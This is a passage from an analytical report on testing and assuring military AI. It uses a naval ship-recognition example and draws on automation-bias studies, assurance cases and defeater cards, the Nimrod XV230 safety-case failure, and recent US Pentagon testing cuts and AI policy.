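In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These estimates are the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong.

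The study's figures for under-reliance are less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But the cadet figure is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The trials therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

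The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. However, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on its accuracy. A navy that tells its operators a model has passed extensive tests will probably increase their reliance on it, whether or not the tests were good.

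The cadets' better results can't yet be attributed to military training. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds. The cadets were volunteers and had not yet served as officers.

Serving personnel may instead favour human advice over AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real AI targeting aid, according to the abstract quoted in full by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on the word of a human intelligence officer than on the AI's. The gap was especially clear when many civilians might be harmed, but disappeared when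 participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically obey a machine. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether approving it would be right. Extra detail might make people more willing to accept bad advice as well as good, so a navy that adds explanations to its screen should test them with both wrong and right labels. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

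In another pair of experiments, people identified threats in a simulation and then heard a robot's advice, which was in fact random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, according to *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants were less willing to reverse a decision that someone was a civilian ally than a decision that someone was an enemy. No navy would knowingly field a system that gave random advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real systems, but the experiments show how much baseless advice can sway people.

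In a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, software that pointed out possible targets didn't improve detection when participants were alert, and detection with the software didn't get worse when they were tired. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An operator in the sixth hour of a watch on the patrol vessel might therefore be unusually confident in a false alarm.

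These experiments used different tasks, people and measures, so the navy can't take a rate from any of them and apply it to its own operators. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators might therefore stop checking a recogniser because it is right 98 times in 100.

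### Testing operators at work

An operational test should use the sort of people who will operate the system in service. The US Department of Defense warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (hand-picked operators who do better than most) as test operators. It also advises testing at ordinary workloads and, within safe limits, at unusual ones.

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit the AutoPractices Project prepared with 49 specialists, usefully defines what operators must be able to do: understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do, choose a suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect how the system is used. An operator who spots a wrong label after the contact report has gone to headquarters understands the problem too late to prevent it.

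For the patrol vessel, the test might record the following:

| Measure | How to record it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of wrong advice | Share of wrong labels that operators correct, by hour of watch | Over-reliance |
| Rejection of right advice | Share of correct labels that operators change | Under-reliance |
| Response to missing advice | Share of ships reported when the system gives no label | Whether operators still look for themselves |
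| Time to intervene | Seconds from label to correction, compared with the time before the report goes out | Whether corrections arrive soon enough to matter |
| Workload | Ratings and performance in quiet periods and sudden rushes | When checking starts to slip |
| Awareness of the situation | Pause the screen and ask where the nearby ships are | Whether operators know more than the screen tells them |
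| Confidence | A rating for each decision, compared with whether it was right | Whether operators know when they might be wrong |
| Knowledge of limits | Ask in advance when the model is unreliable | Whether training has worked |

Observing how operators use a system gives better evidence than asking them, because they may say in a questionnaire that they check every label and then check one in five. In a pilot study, the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations and recorded their choices instead of relying on surveys alone. The findings suggest that people sometimes give an AI's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume.

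The same operators should also do the task without the AI. Otherwise, as the undersea study shows, the navy could credit the recogniser with results that its operators would have achieved anyway. The navy could copy the design used in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). Participants looked for mines in sonar images without automated help, then with a system that raised fewer false alarms and with one that raised more. The researchers told only one group about the change in the false-alarm rate, so they could separate the effect of the system from that of the briefing.

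Briefings can easily spoil an operational test. It is fair to tell operators that the model mislabels about 2 warships in 100 if every crew will be told the same in service. But telling them that the exercise contains deliberate mistakes spoils the test, because they will look for mistakes during the exercise and stop when it ends. An observer standing behind them may have a similar effect.

Waiting for the model to make mistakes naturally would take far too long. If 2 per cent of ships are warships and the model mislabels 2 per cent of those, an operator will see about 4 mislabelled warships in every 10,000 ships, so the navy would need about 75,000 ships to collect 30 such errors. It has to plant errors instead, using images that the model has mislabelled, and keep them rare enough that operators don't begin to expect them.

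One workable plan is to place one wrong label in the last hour of each of 30 watches, with a different operator each time. Operators would know that some watches over the coming months will include test images, but not which ones. A supervisor would stop any false reports before they reached headquarters. If operators correct at least 20 of the 30 labels, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that they correct more than half of such errors. If they correct only 12, it should shorten the watch or redesign the screen, then repeat the test with operators who haven't seen the images.

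## Building the assurance case and having it challenged

After testing, the navy has error rates for its ship recogniser, records of what operators did with wrong labels, and supplier documents. It still has to explain why this evidence makes the system acceptable for patrolling the strait, and that explanation is called the assurance case. British defence organisations usually call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

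Many engineering standards work roughly like checklists, which are simpler than assurance cases. Engineers rate how dangerous a failure would be, then choose from the safety measures listed for that rating. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this works badly for trained models. At the strictest rating, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. Models for common classification tasks make a mistake between once in 10 and once in 1,000 uses, even after developers have applied many of the usual remedies. Engineers therefore have to argue that something else in the system, such as an operator or a monitor, makes up for the model's mistakes.

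### The parts of a case

An assurance case begins with a top claim about the whole system in its intended use. Its writers divide that claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test or an inspection to support it. The argument explains how the evidence supports the sub-claims and how the sub-claims support the top claim. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whose work underlies the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, says people often neglect the argument. The authority, which regulates British military aircraft, offers no template because people might fill one in without thinking.

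A case also needs to state its assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the argument to work. Adler and Klaes distinguish assumptions that another component's maker can guarantee from those that restrict how people use the system. For example, an infrared camera can detect a factory worker only if the worker's body heat is visible, so the factory may have to limit what its workers wear. If a supplier states its assumptions, a navy buying its model can use the supplier's case as part of its own. The supplier makes claims about the model, and the navy checks that its use of the model meets the supplier's assumptions.

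AI makes some familiar assumptions unsafe. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn about updates by an outside company that the system's owner does not control, and about comparisons with people or older systems that nobody formally certified, such as the navy's lookouts. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and offer reusable templates, which could help a team notice, for example, that it has plenty of test results but no field data. Their worked case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which operates in very different conditions from a naval system in a contested strait.

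Teams should develop the assurance case alongside the system. Kelly proposes a preliminary version once the requirements exist, an interim version after the initial design, and an operational version just before use. A team that starts after the design is final may discover a serious fault too late to afford a redesign, and end up trying to justify the fault rather than fix it. The American framework from Kapusta and colleagues is iterative. A team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, then submits the case for review and acceptance.

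### A case for the ship recogniser

The navy's first test did not support its claim about the model. Suppose it has since tested the model on 1,000 new encounters with undisguised warships, all inside the envelope, and the model failed 10 times, where the test plan allowed 12 failures. In a separate test, operators corrected 21 of 30 planted errors. A compact case might look like this.

**Top claim:** within the operating envelope, the patrol system reports no more than 1 warship in 100 to headquarters as a civilian vessel.

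| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels no more than 2 in 100 warships as merchant or fishing vessels | 10 failures in 1,000 encounters | The ships tested resemble those in the strait | The test included few small patrol craft |
| Operators correct at least half of those labels, even late in a watch | 21 of 30 planted errors corrected | Real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones | All 30 watches took place in summer |
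| Outside the envelope, the screen shows no label | Integration tests in fog, at night and beyond three kilometres | The monitor measures visibility and distance correctly | Patchy fog may confuse the monitor |

The first two sub-claims together give the 1 per cent limit in the top claim, as the team calculated when it first wrote them. Under the third sub-claim, the system offers no labels in conditions where the other two have no support. A full case would add limits on false alarms and "unknown" labels.

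The confidence in the top claim is easier to get wrong. If the navy had shown each of the first two sub-claims with exactly 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 10 per cent, leaving 90 per cent confidence in the top claim. The actual results are stronger. Ten failures in 1,000 rule out a 2 per cent error rate with about 99 per cent confidence, and 21 corrections in 30 rule out a correction rate of half or less with about 98 per cent confidence. Together they give roughly 97 per cent confidence in the top claim, provided the assumptions hold.

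### Two defeaters

A useful defeater is specific. Reviewers often phrase one as an exception to the claim, beginning with "unless". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless it meets unexpected turbulence higher up. They complain that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to investigate.

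Suppose an engineer reads the navy's case and objects that the claim about the model holds *unless the vessel's computer compresses the images first*. The testers had used images straight from the camera. To answer the objection, the navy runs the same 1,000 encounters through the vessel's own computer. Failures rise from 10 to 11, still within the permitted 12, and confidence in the top claim falls only to about 96 per cent. The navy keeps the claim and adds the compression setting as an assumption. If someone later compresses the images further to save bandwidth, the navy will have to answer the objection again.

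An intelligence analyst then objects that the top claim holds *unless the warship is disguised*. This objection is harder to answer because the model mislabelled 5 of 50 disguised warships in the navy's earlier test. Even if operators corrected half of such errors, about 5 in 100 disguised warships would be reported to headquarters as civilian vessels, five times the permitted rate.

Limiting the claim to undisguised warships wouldn't be enough, because operators can see fog and stop trusting the labels, but they won't notice a good disguise. The navy therefore also has to restrict how the labels are used. Headquarters may send a drone to inspect a ship labelled "warship", but may not use a "merchant" or "fishing" label to rule a warship out. This makes the system less useful than the programme team had hoped, and the approving official should learn that from the assurance case.

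Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a standard card. They drew on 46 papers and their own experience to identify 16 things that a good record should contain, grouped under six questions. The navy's card for disguise might read as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The top claim, because the model mislabelled 5 of 50 disguised warships |
| Why does it matter? | An enemy can choose to use a disguise every time |
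| Who raised it? | An intelligence analyst, with no specialist in image recognition |
| When could it arise? | On any patrol; review the card whenever a new disguise appears |
| Where does it apply? | The recognition model, in daylight and clear weather |
| How has the navy responded? | It has restricted the use of civilian labels, but busy staff may ignore the restriction |

The cards make weak answers easier to see. In one example from Gohar and colleagues, a drone avoids collisions by combining radar, camera and radio signals. Its designers assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors, making the drone alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The listed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it doesn't address radar clutter, which the card lists as another cause.

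### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can contain every required part and still be dangerously wrong. British defence learned this from the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

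The aircraft most likely caught fire because fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, seeped into an enclosed bay and reached a very hot air duct. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to the design decisions to fit the duct in about 1969, extend the hot-air system in about 1979 and add permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part failed on the day. If so, mechanics looking for broken parts would have found nothing, and only an analysis of the design could have revealed the danger.

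The safety case was supposed to provide that analysis. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

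BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". One of them was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

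The project team and QinetiQ could both have stopped it. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, had not read BAE's reports carefully and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

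There was also a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. But the people involved generally believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists the factual errors that resulted. An AI assurance case could easily repeat them.

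| What the Nimrod case stated | What was true | A similar error in the patrol vessel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the bay | The bay had neither | The case relies on a fog monitor that engineers removed from the final version |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight | The case assumes that labels appear only in contact reports, but another crew uses them to track targets |
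| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none | The case quotes results from clean lenses, though salt has damaged those at sea |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 | The case uses the supplier's error rate, though operators' logs contain far more errors |

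Air crews could have used their daily experience to correct the error about the duct. However, few people at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew that the safety case existed, and people could see all of it only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping such cases but bringing them in-house, making them shorter and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The manual now devotes much of a chapter to the Nimrod case, and the guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has an appendix on its lessons. But the manual still uses the name "safety case" and still defines one as a "compelling"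 argument that a system is safe, which encourages authors to persuade instead of doing the checking that the Nimrod project needed.

Bringing the work in-house is harder with AI, because the supplier often knows much more about the model than the ministry does. It would be sensible for the navy to write and own the argument, the supplier to provide evidence for its part, and outsiders to look for what both have missed.

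### Who reviews the case

Several people should read the patrol vessel's case, each for a different purpose. Operators and maintainers check that it describes the system they actually use. An independent reviewer tries to refute the argument. Legal and safety advisers examine the parts they are responsible for. The approving official reads a short report that lists the most serious open defeaters first, a kind of report the Nimrod customers never received.

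British military aviation separates the people who write safety arguments from those who regulate them, so that no part of the ministry both prepares an argument and approves it. Separation alone isn't enough. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but its signature was worthless because nobody there had read the reports. An independent reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence, enough skill to question it, and the freedom to refuse approval without losing pay or promotion. Governments can remove these conditions quickly, as American cuts to independent testing have shown.

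The Military Aviation Authority's manual gives five basic questions for any safety case. What are we looking at? What could go wrong? How bad could it be? What has anyone done, or what could they do, about it? What if it happens anyway? For an AI system, a reviewer could add more pointed ones:

- Did the testers use the version that the navy will field?
- Who chose the test images, and did the team set the pass mark before seeing the results?
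- Which safeguards has the reviewer personally seen working?
- What do operators do on an ordinary night, as opposed to what the manual tells them to do?
- What result would have made the team give up the claim?

Auditors too often ask whether the paperwork follows the procedure. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an auditor could confirm that the patrol vessel's case has a section on fog without checking at sea whether the labels disappear.

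Competent reviewers will sometimes disagree with the team that wrote the case. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 30 summer watches provide too little evidence about operators in winter, and the technical lead thinks they are enough. The team can run winter trials, limit the claim to summer, or refer the dispute to the authority that JSP 936 makes responsible for that level of risk. If they refer it, both sides should write down their positions so that the official can decide between the two arguments, which a compromise text would hide.

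Kapusta and colleagues propose a process that repeats until the right people accept the case, with no limit on the number of attempts. This is reasonable when each attempt brings better evidence, but a determined team could also wear a reviewer down by improving only the wording. Keeping the rejected versions would help later readers tell which had happened. Gohar and colleagues similarly want records of challenges and rebuttals to be kept, since a rejected argument can be as informative as an accepted one.

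### Senior officers, ethics advisers and lawyers

Britain's RAISOs oversee governance rather than individual systems. Each submits an annual statement, with auditable evidence, about how their organisation complies with the ministry's AI policy. A navy could therefore have a satisfactory annual statement and a poor assurance case for its ship recogniser.

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence summarised the first statements. Organisations that combined strong leadership with technical skill had made early progress, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported not yet using AI. The most significant problem across the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some organisations had succeeded by appointing working-level AI officers who could pass problems up to the RAISO, and the larger ones wanted dedicated support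 teams.

The ministry is less reassuring about complex and high-risk applications. It says strong assurance is important for them, but describes no such application passing or failing a review. It acknowledges that people working on sensitive projects need timely expert advice, and that senior staff need more training. It also warns that some organisations lack the maturity to act as "intelligent customers". The Nimrod Review used the same phrase in 2009, when it found that the project team had failed to be an intelligent customer.

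In this assessment of itself, the ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity and that organisations manage ethical risks appropriately, but it publishes neither the statements nor a measure that would let an outsider check these conclusions. It reports that most organisations sought external challenge but doesn't describe anything they changed as a result. The closing summary urges the ministry to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version has no section for them.

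The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel brings in some outside criticism. It was established in 2021 and had met ten times by October 2025. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel helped to develop the ministry's ethical principles and has reviewed draft policy and real case studies. But it only advises and doesn't approve systems, and a programme team can't cite the panel's existence as evidence that anyone has challenged the team's assurance case.

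Minutes of the panel's May 2024 meeting show its value and its limits (MOD, 2024). Participants warned that ethical risk assessments could become a "tick-box exercise" and said that safety cases might need reassessment as conditions change. They described the panel as a "sounding board". The outside experts present included an engineer from BAE Systems, which sells to the ministry, and officials still had to compile members' conflicts of interest for publication. An industry engineer may have knowledge that an academic lacks, but readers of the panel's advice should know who employs its members.

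Unlike the rest of the case, legal review concerns whether a system would break international law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would do so in some or all circumstances. An unarmed patrol vessel that reports passing ships might not obviously need such a review. If a warship began using the vessel's labels to select targets, lawyers would have to consider the recogniser as part of an attack. They would then need to know how often the model labels a fishing boat as a warship, as well as its 10 per cent error rate for disguised ships.

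Legal reviewers need much of the same evidence as technical ones, and a change in the system's use can make their earlier advice irrelevant. At the May 2024 meeting, participants said the ministry must not treat legality as a separate consideration, because some requirements are not negotiable. The assurance case can include a trade-off between a patrol's speed and its accuracy, but an operational benefit can't offset an unlawful use. The participants also wanted future AI guidance to cover Article 36 reviews.

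### Confirmation bias and box-ticking

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage people to prove what they already believe. An author asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and a customer who wants the system has little reason to object. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophecies", and that consultants who might never have seen the equipment often wrote them. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them by following a standard format.

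Diagrams can make the problem worse. Many authors draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Haddon-Cave had seen trees several yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. Kelly makes a related criticism of boxes in which the team claims to have dealt with every hazard and cites a long hazard log. The claim looks like a conclusion, but the reader has to search the log to check it.

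These habits have persisted despite warnings. In 2001, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash criticised bureaucratic safety cases, reliance on outside consultants and shallow audits. Work on the Nimrod safety case began that same year, and the ministry's contractors and officials went on to make all of those mistakes.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the method can be made to counter the author's bias. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid suggest arguing that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and stating where more work is needed. Explicit defeaters go further because they require the author to look for contrary evidence. Independent reviewers can then add objections the author overlooked or avoided.

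But teams can manipulate defeaters too, by listing objections they can easily answer and leaving out the serious ones. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking". The navy could fill 20 cards with questions about screen brightness and cable connectors and never mention disguise. Having outsiders write some of the cards would make this harder, and so would putting the most serious unanswered card on the first page.

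The Nimrod accident is the best evidence for the reply, though only for part of it. A crew member could have pointed out that the duct stayed in use during flight, and anyone who inspected the bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression equipment. Informed challenge would very probably have caught these errors. But this is one accident, examined in hindsight, so it can't show how often ordinary reviewers find such mistakes. The accident also shows that an independent adviser is no help if they don't read the case.

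The evidence for defeater cards is weaker. In two case studies, one of a drone and one of a molecular device for uses such as drug delivery, Gohar and colleagues found that writing the cards revealed unstated assumptions. They wrote those cards themselves and leave user studies to future work. Their results make the method look practical, but don't show that it reduces confirmation bias or that other people would find more faults by using it. Defeater cards are a *recommended* practice.

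The ministry could test the idea cheaply. It could take one assurance case, insert ten errors like those in the Nimrod case, and give copies to two groups of reviewers with similar experience. One group would check the case against a compliance list, while the other would spend the same time writing defeaters. The ministry should then count how many of the ten errors each group found and how many false objections it raised.

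## Deciding to field a system under time pressure

The navy now has an assurance case for its patrol vessel, along with the reviewers' objections, and an official has to decide whether to use the system. Suppose a hostile fleet has begun moving through the strait, and headquarters wants an answer this month.

### What the authority weighs

Whether a system's test results are good enough to field it depends partly on what the navy would do without it. If lookouts on a crewed boat misreport 4 in 100 warships as civilian vessels, a system that misreports 1 in 100 is an improvement, even if some doubts remain. If nobody has measured the lookouts' error rate, the official has to guess it to make the comparison.

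The official also has to consider whether the navy could undo a mistake. Headquarters can correct a wrong contact report an hour later, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. The use must also be lawful, whatever its military value. Callahan suggests asking whether anyone can prove that a specific system meets its legal obligations in a specific context, which is easier to answer than whether AI in general is trustworthy.

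Finally, the official should ask what a delay would achieve. If they waited three months for winter trials, they would learn whether operators still catch wrong labels in winter. They would learn nothing about the system by waiting that long for a committee to meet, and the strait would be just as poorly watched in the meantime.

### Conditions and staged release

An authority can approve a system with conditions, each of which should answer a particular doubt in the assurance case.

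| Condition | Patrol vessel example | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | A label may prompt a closer look, but may not rule out a warship or select a target | The model often mislabels disguised warships |
| Limit on users | Only operators who have practised with wrong labels | New operators may not know when to distrust the system |
| Fixed version | No change to the model or the image compression without approval | The tests covered one version |
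| Expiry date | Approval ends on 1 November unless the authority renews it | All the operator trials took place in summer |
| Duty to collect evidence | Headquarters records what small patrol craft turned out to be | The tests included few of them |
| Stop rule | The unit commander switches off the labels after three misreported warships in a month | The real error rate may be higher than the tests suggested |

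Simple arithmetic can help set the stop rule. Suppose 50 warships pass each month. If the system misreports 1 in 100, the chance of three or more misreports in a month is only about 1.4 per cent. If it misreports 20 in 100, three or more are almost certain. The rule works only if headquarters finds out what the ships were.

The navy could release the system in stages. At first, the vessel might patrol with the recogniser running while headquarters relies only on the lookouts. This would let the navy compare the two without acting on a wrong label. Next, one crew might use the labels under the conditions in the table. With full approval, every suitable crew could use the system within its operating envelope until someone withdrew permission.

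Limited release also has the advantage that the programme team has to produce evidence for continuing when the release expires, whereas under full approval a critic has to produce evidence for stopping. This advantage disappears if the authority renews a limited release automatically, so the authority should write down in advance what result would justify the next stage.

Some American policy already follows this approach. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires military services and defence agencies to set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep monitoring them in operation. The organisation that wants the capability therefore also judges whether the evidence is sufficient, which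 makes an independent check more important.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) as such a check for major American weapons. The office oversees realistic tests and reports to Congress each year, but it doesn't decide whether to field a weapon. Its reports matter because they attract attention. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said the Air Force's own test centre may lack the clout to get a problem fixed.

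Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. He gave managers seven days to notify the civilians losing their posts and to end contractor support. He wrote that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

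The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Some groups regained more of their lost posts than others. The cyber programme fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four, then rose to five.

The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists cancelled and merged programmes among the reasons, so the staff cuts don't account for the whole drop. Coverage is thinnest for the faster development routes known as the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such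 projects were on the list in February 2026. An AI system developed this way could reach troops without the office examining it.

The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with operational shortfalls that nobody had documented. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director maintains that the office continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

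Staff who have lost colleagues have a reason to emphasise the damage, but the office's own data record the falls in posts and programmes. The data show that the office has less capacity to find faults in weapons generally, though not that more faulty weapons, or any faulty AI, reached troops.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

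The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and security authorisations. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. It could therefore waive an operational test that exists only in departmental policy, but not one that Congress requires.

The strategy also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to have the latest frontier models available for deployment within 30 days of their public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppliers' ability to meet this target is to be a primary criterion in future purchases.

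Thirty days is long enough for many automated tests, which can run thousands of cases overnight, but short for trials with people and equipment. The navy's 149 warship encounters, for example, would take 38 days. The American 30-day target doesn't apply to specialised models like the ship recogniser, but a frontier model that supports commanders also needs realistic trials.

Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on the mission. The department also measures how quickly its leading projects deploy AI. None of these measures is an error rate, though the measure of mission effect could include one. High usage, like a high approval rate, may only mean that operators trust the system too much.

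The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, and set a six-month deadline for a first demonstration of each. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed this July deadline and had not explained the projects' status by mid-August. If so, speeding up approvals was not enough to deliver the projects on time.

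### NSPM-11 and the responsibility for assurance

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is broader. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security roles. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The memorandum requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is more ambitious than Britain's JSP 936, which warns against expecting systems to behave reliably outside those conditions.

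The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make it harder for a supplier to replace a tested model with an untested one. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

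NSPM-11 gives the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. The same officials must also submit standard test methods for review. The memorandum calls for access to frontier models "without delay", but the 30-day target for deploying new models comes from the January strategy. The memorandum therefore doesn't support Kane and Chaudhry's claims, as worded, that it identifies no office responsible for assurance and mandates the deployment of new models within a month.

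They are right that the White House provides no money for this work. A proposed AI test range is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to pay for it. The named officials have to write strategies and methods, which is different from testing a particular system and telling a commander that it isn't ready. The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Some of the methods may be classified, so outsiders can't judge progress only by what the government publishes.

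GAO found in October 2026 that the CDAO is mainly responsible for overseeing responsible AI in the department, while the services and agencies carry out the work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's summary of the audit, says the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. It also reports that the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of 64 planned tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

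According to Kane and Chaudhry, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to require a testing sandbox (a protected environment for trying out AI), a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to assign accountability for AI oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the department had established none of them. The act also directed the department to set up a national security AI institute at a university, but the institute focuses on research and training, so it wouldn't necessarily test systems before use. GAO has also asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee projects on the faster acquisition route.

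### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

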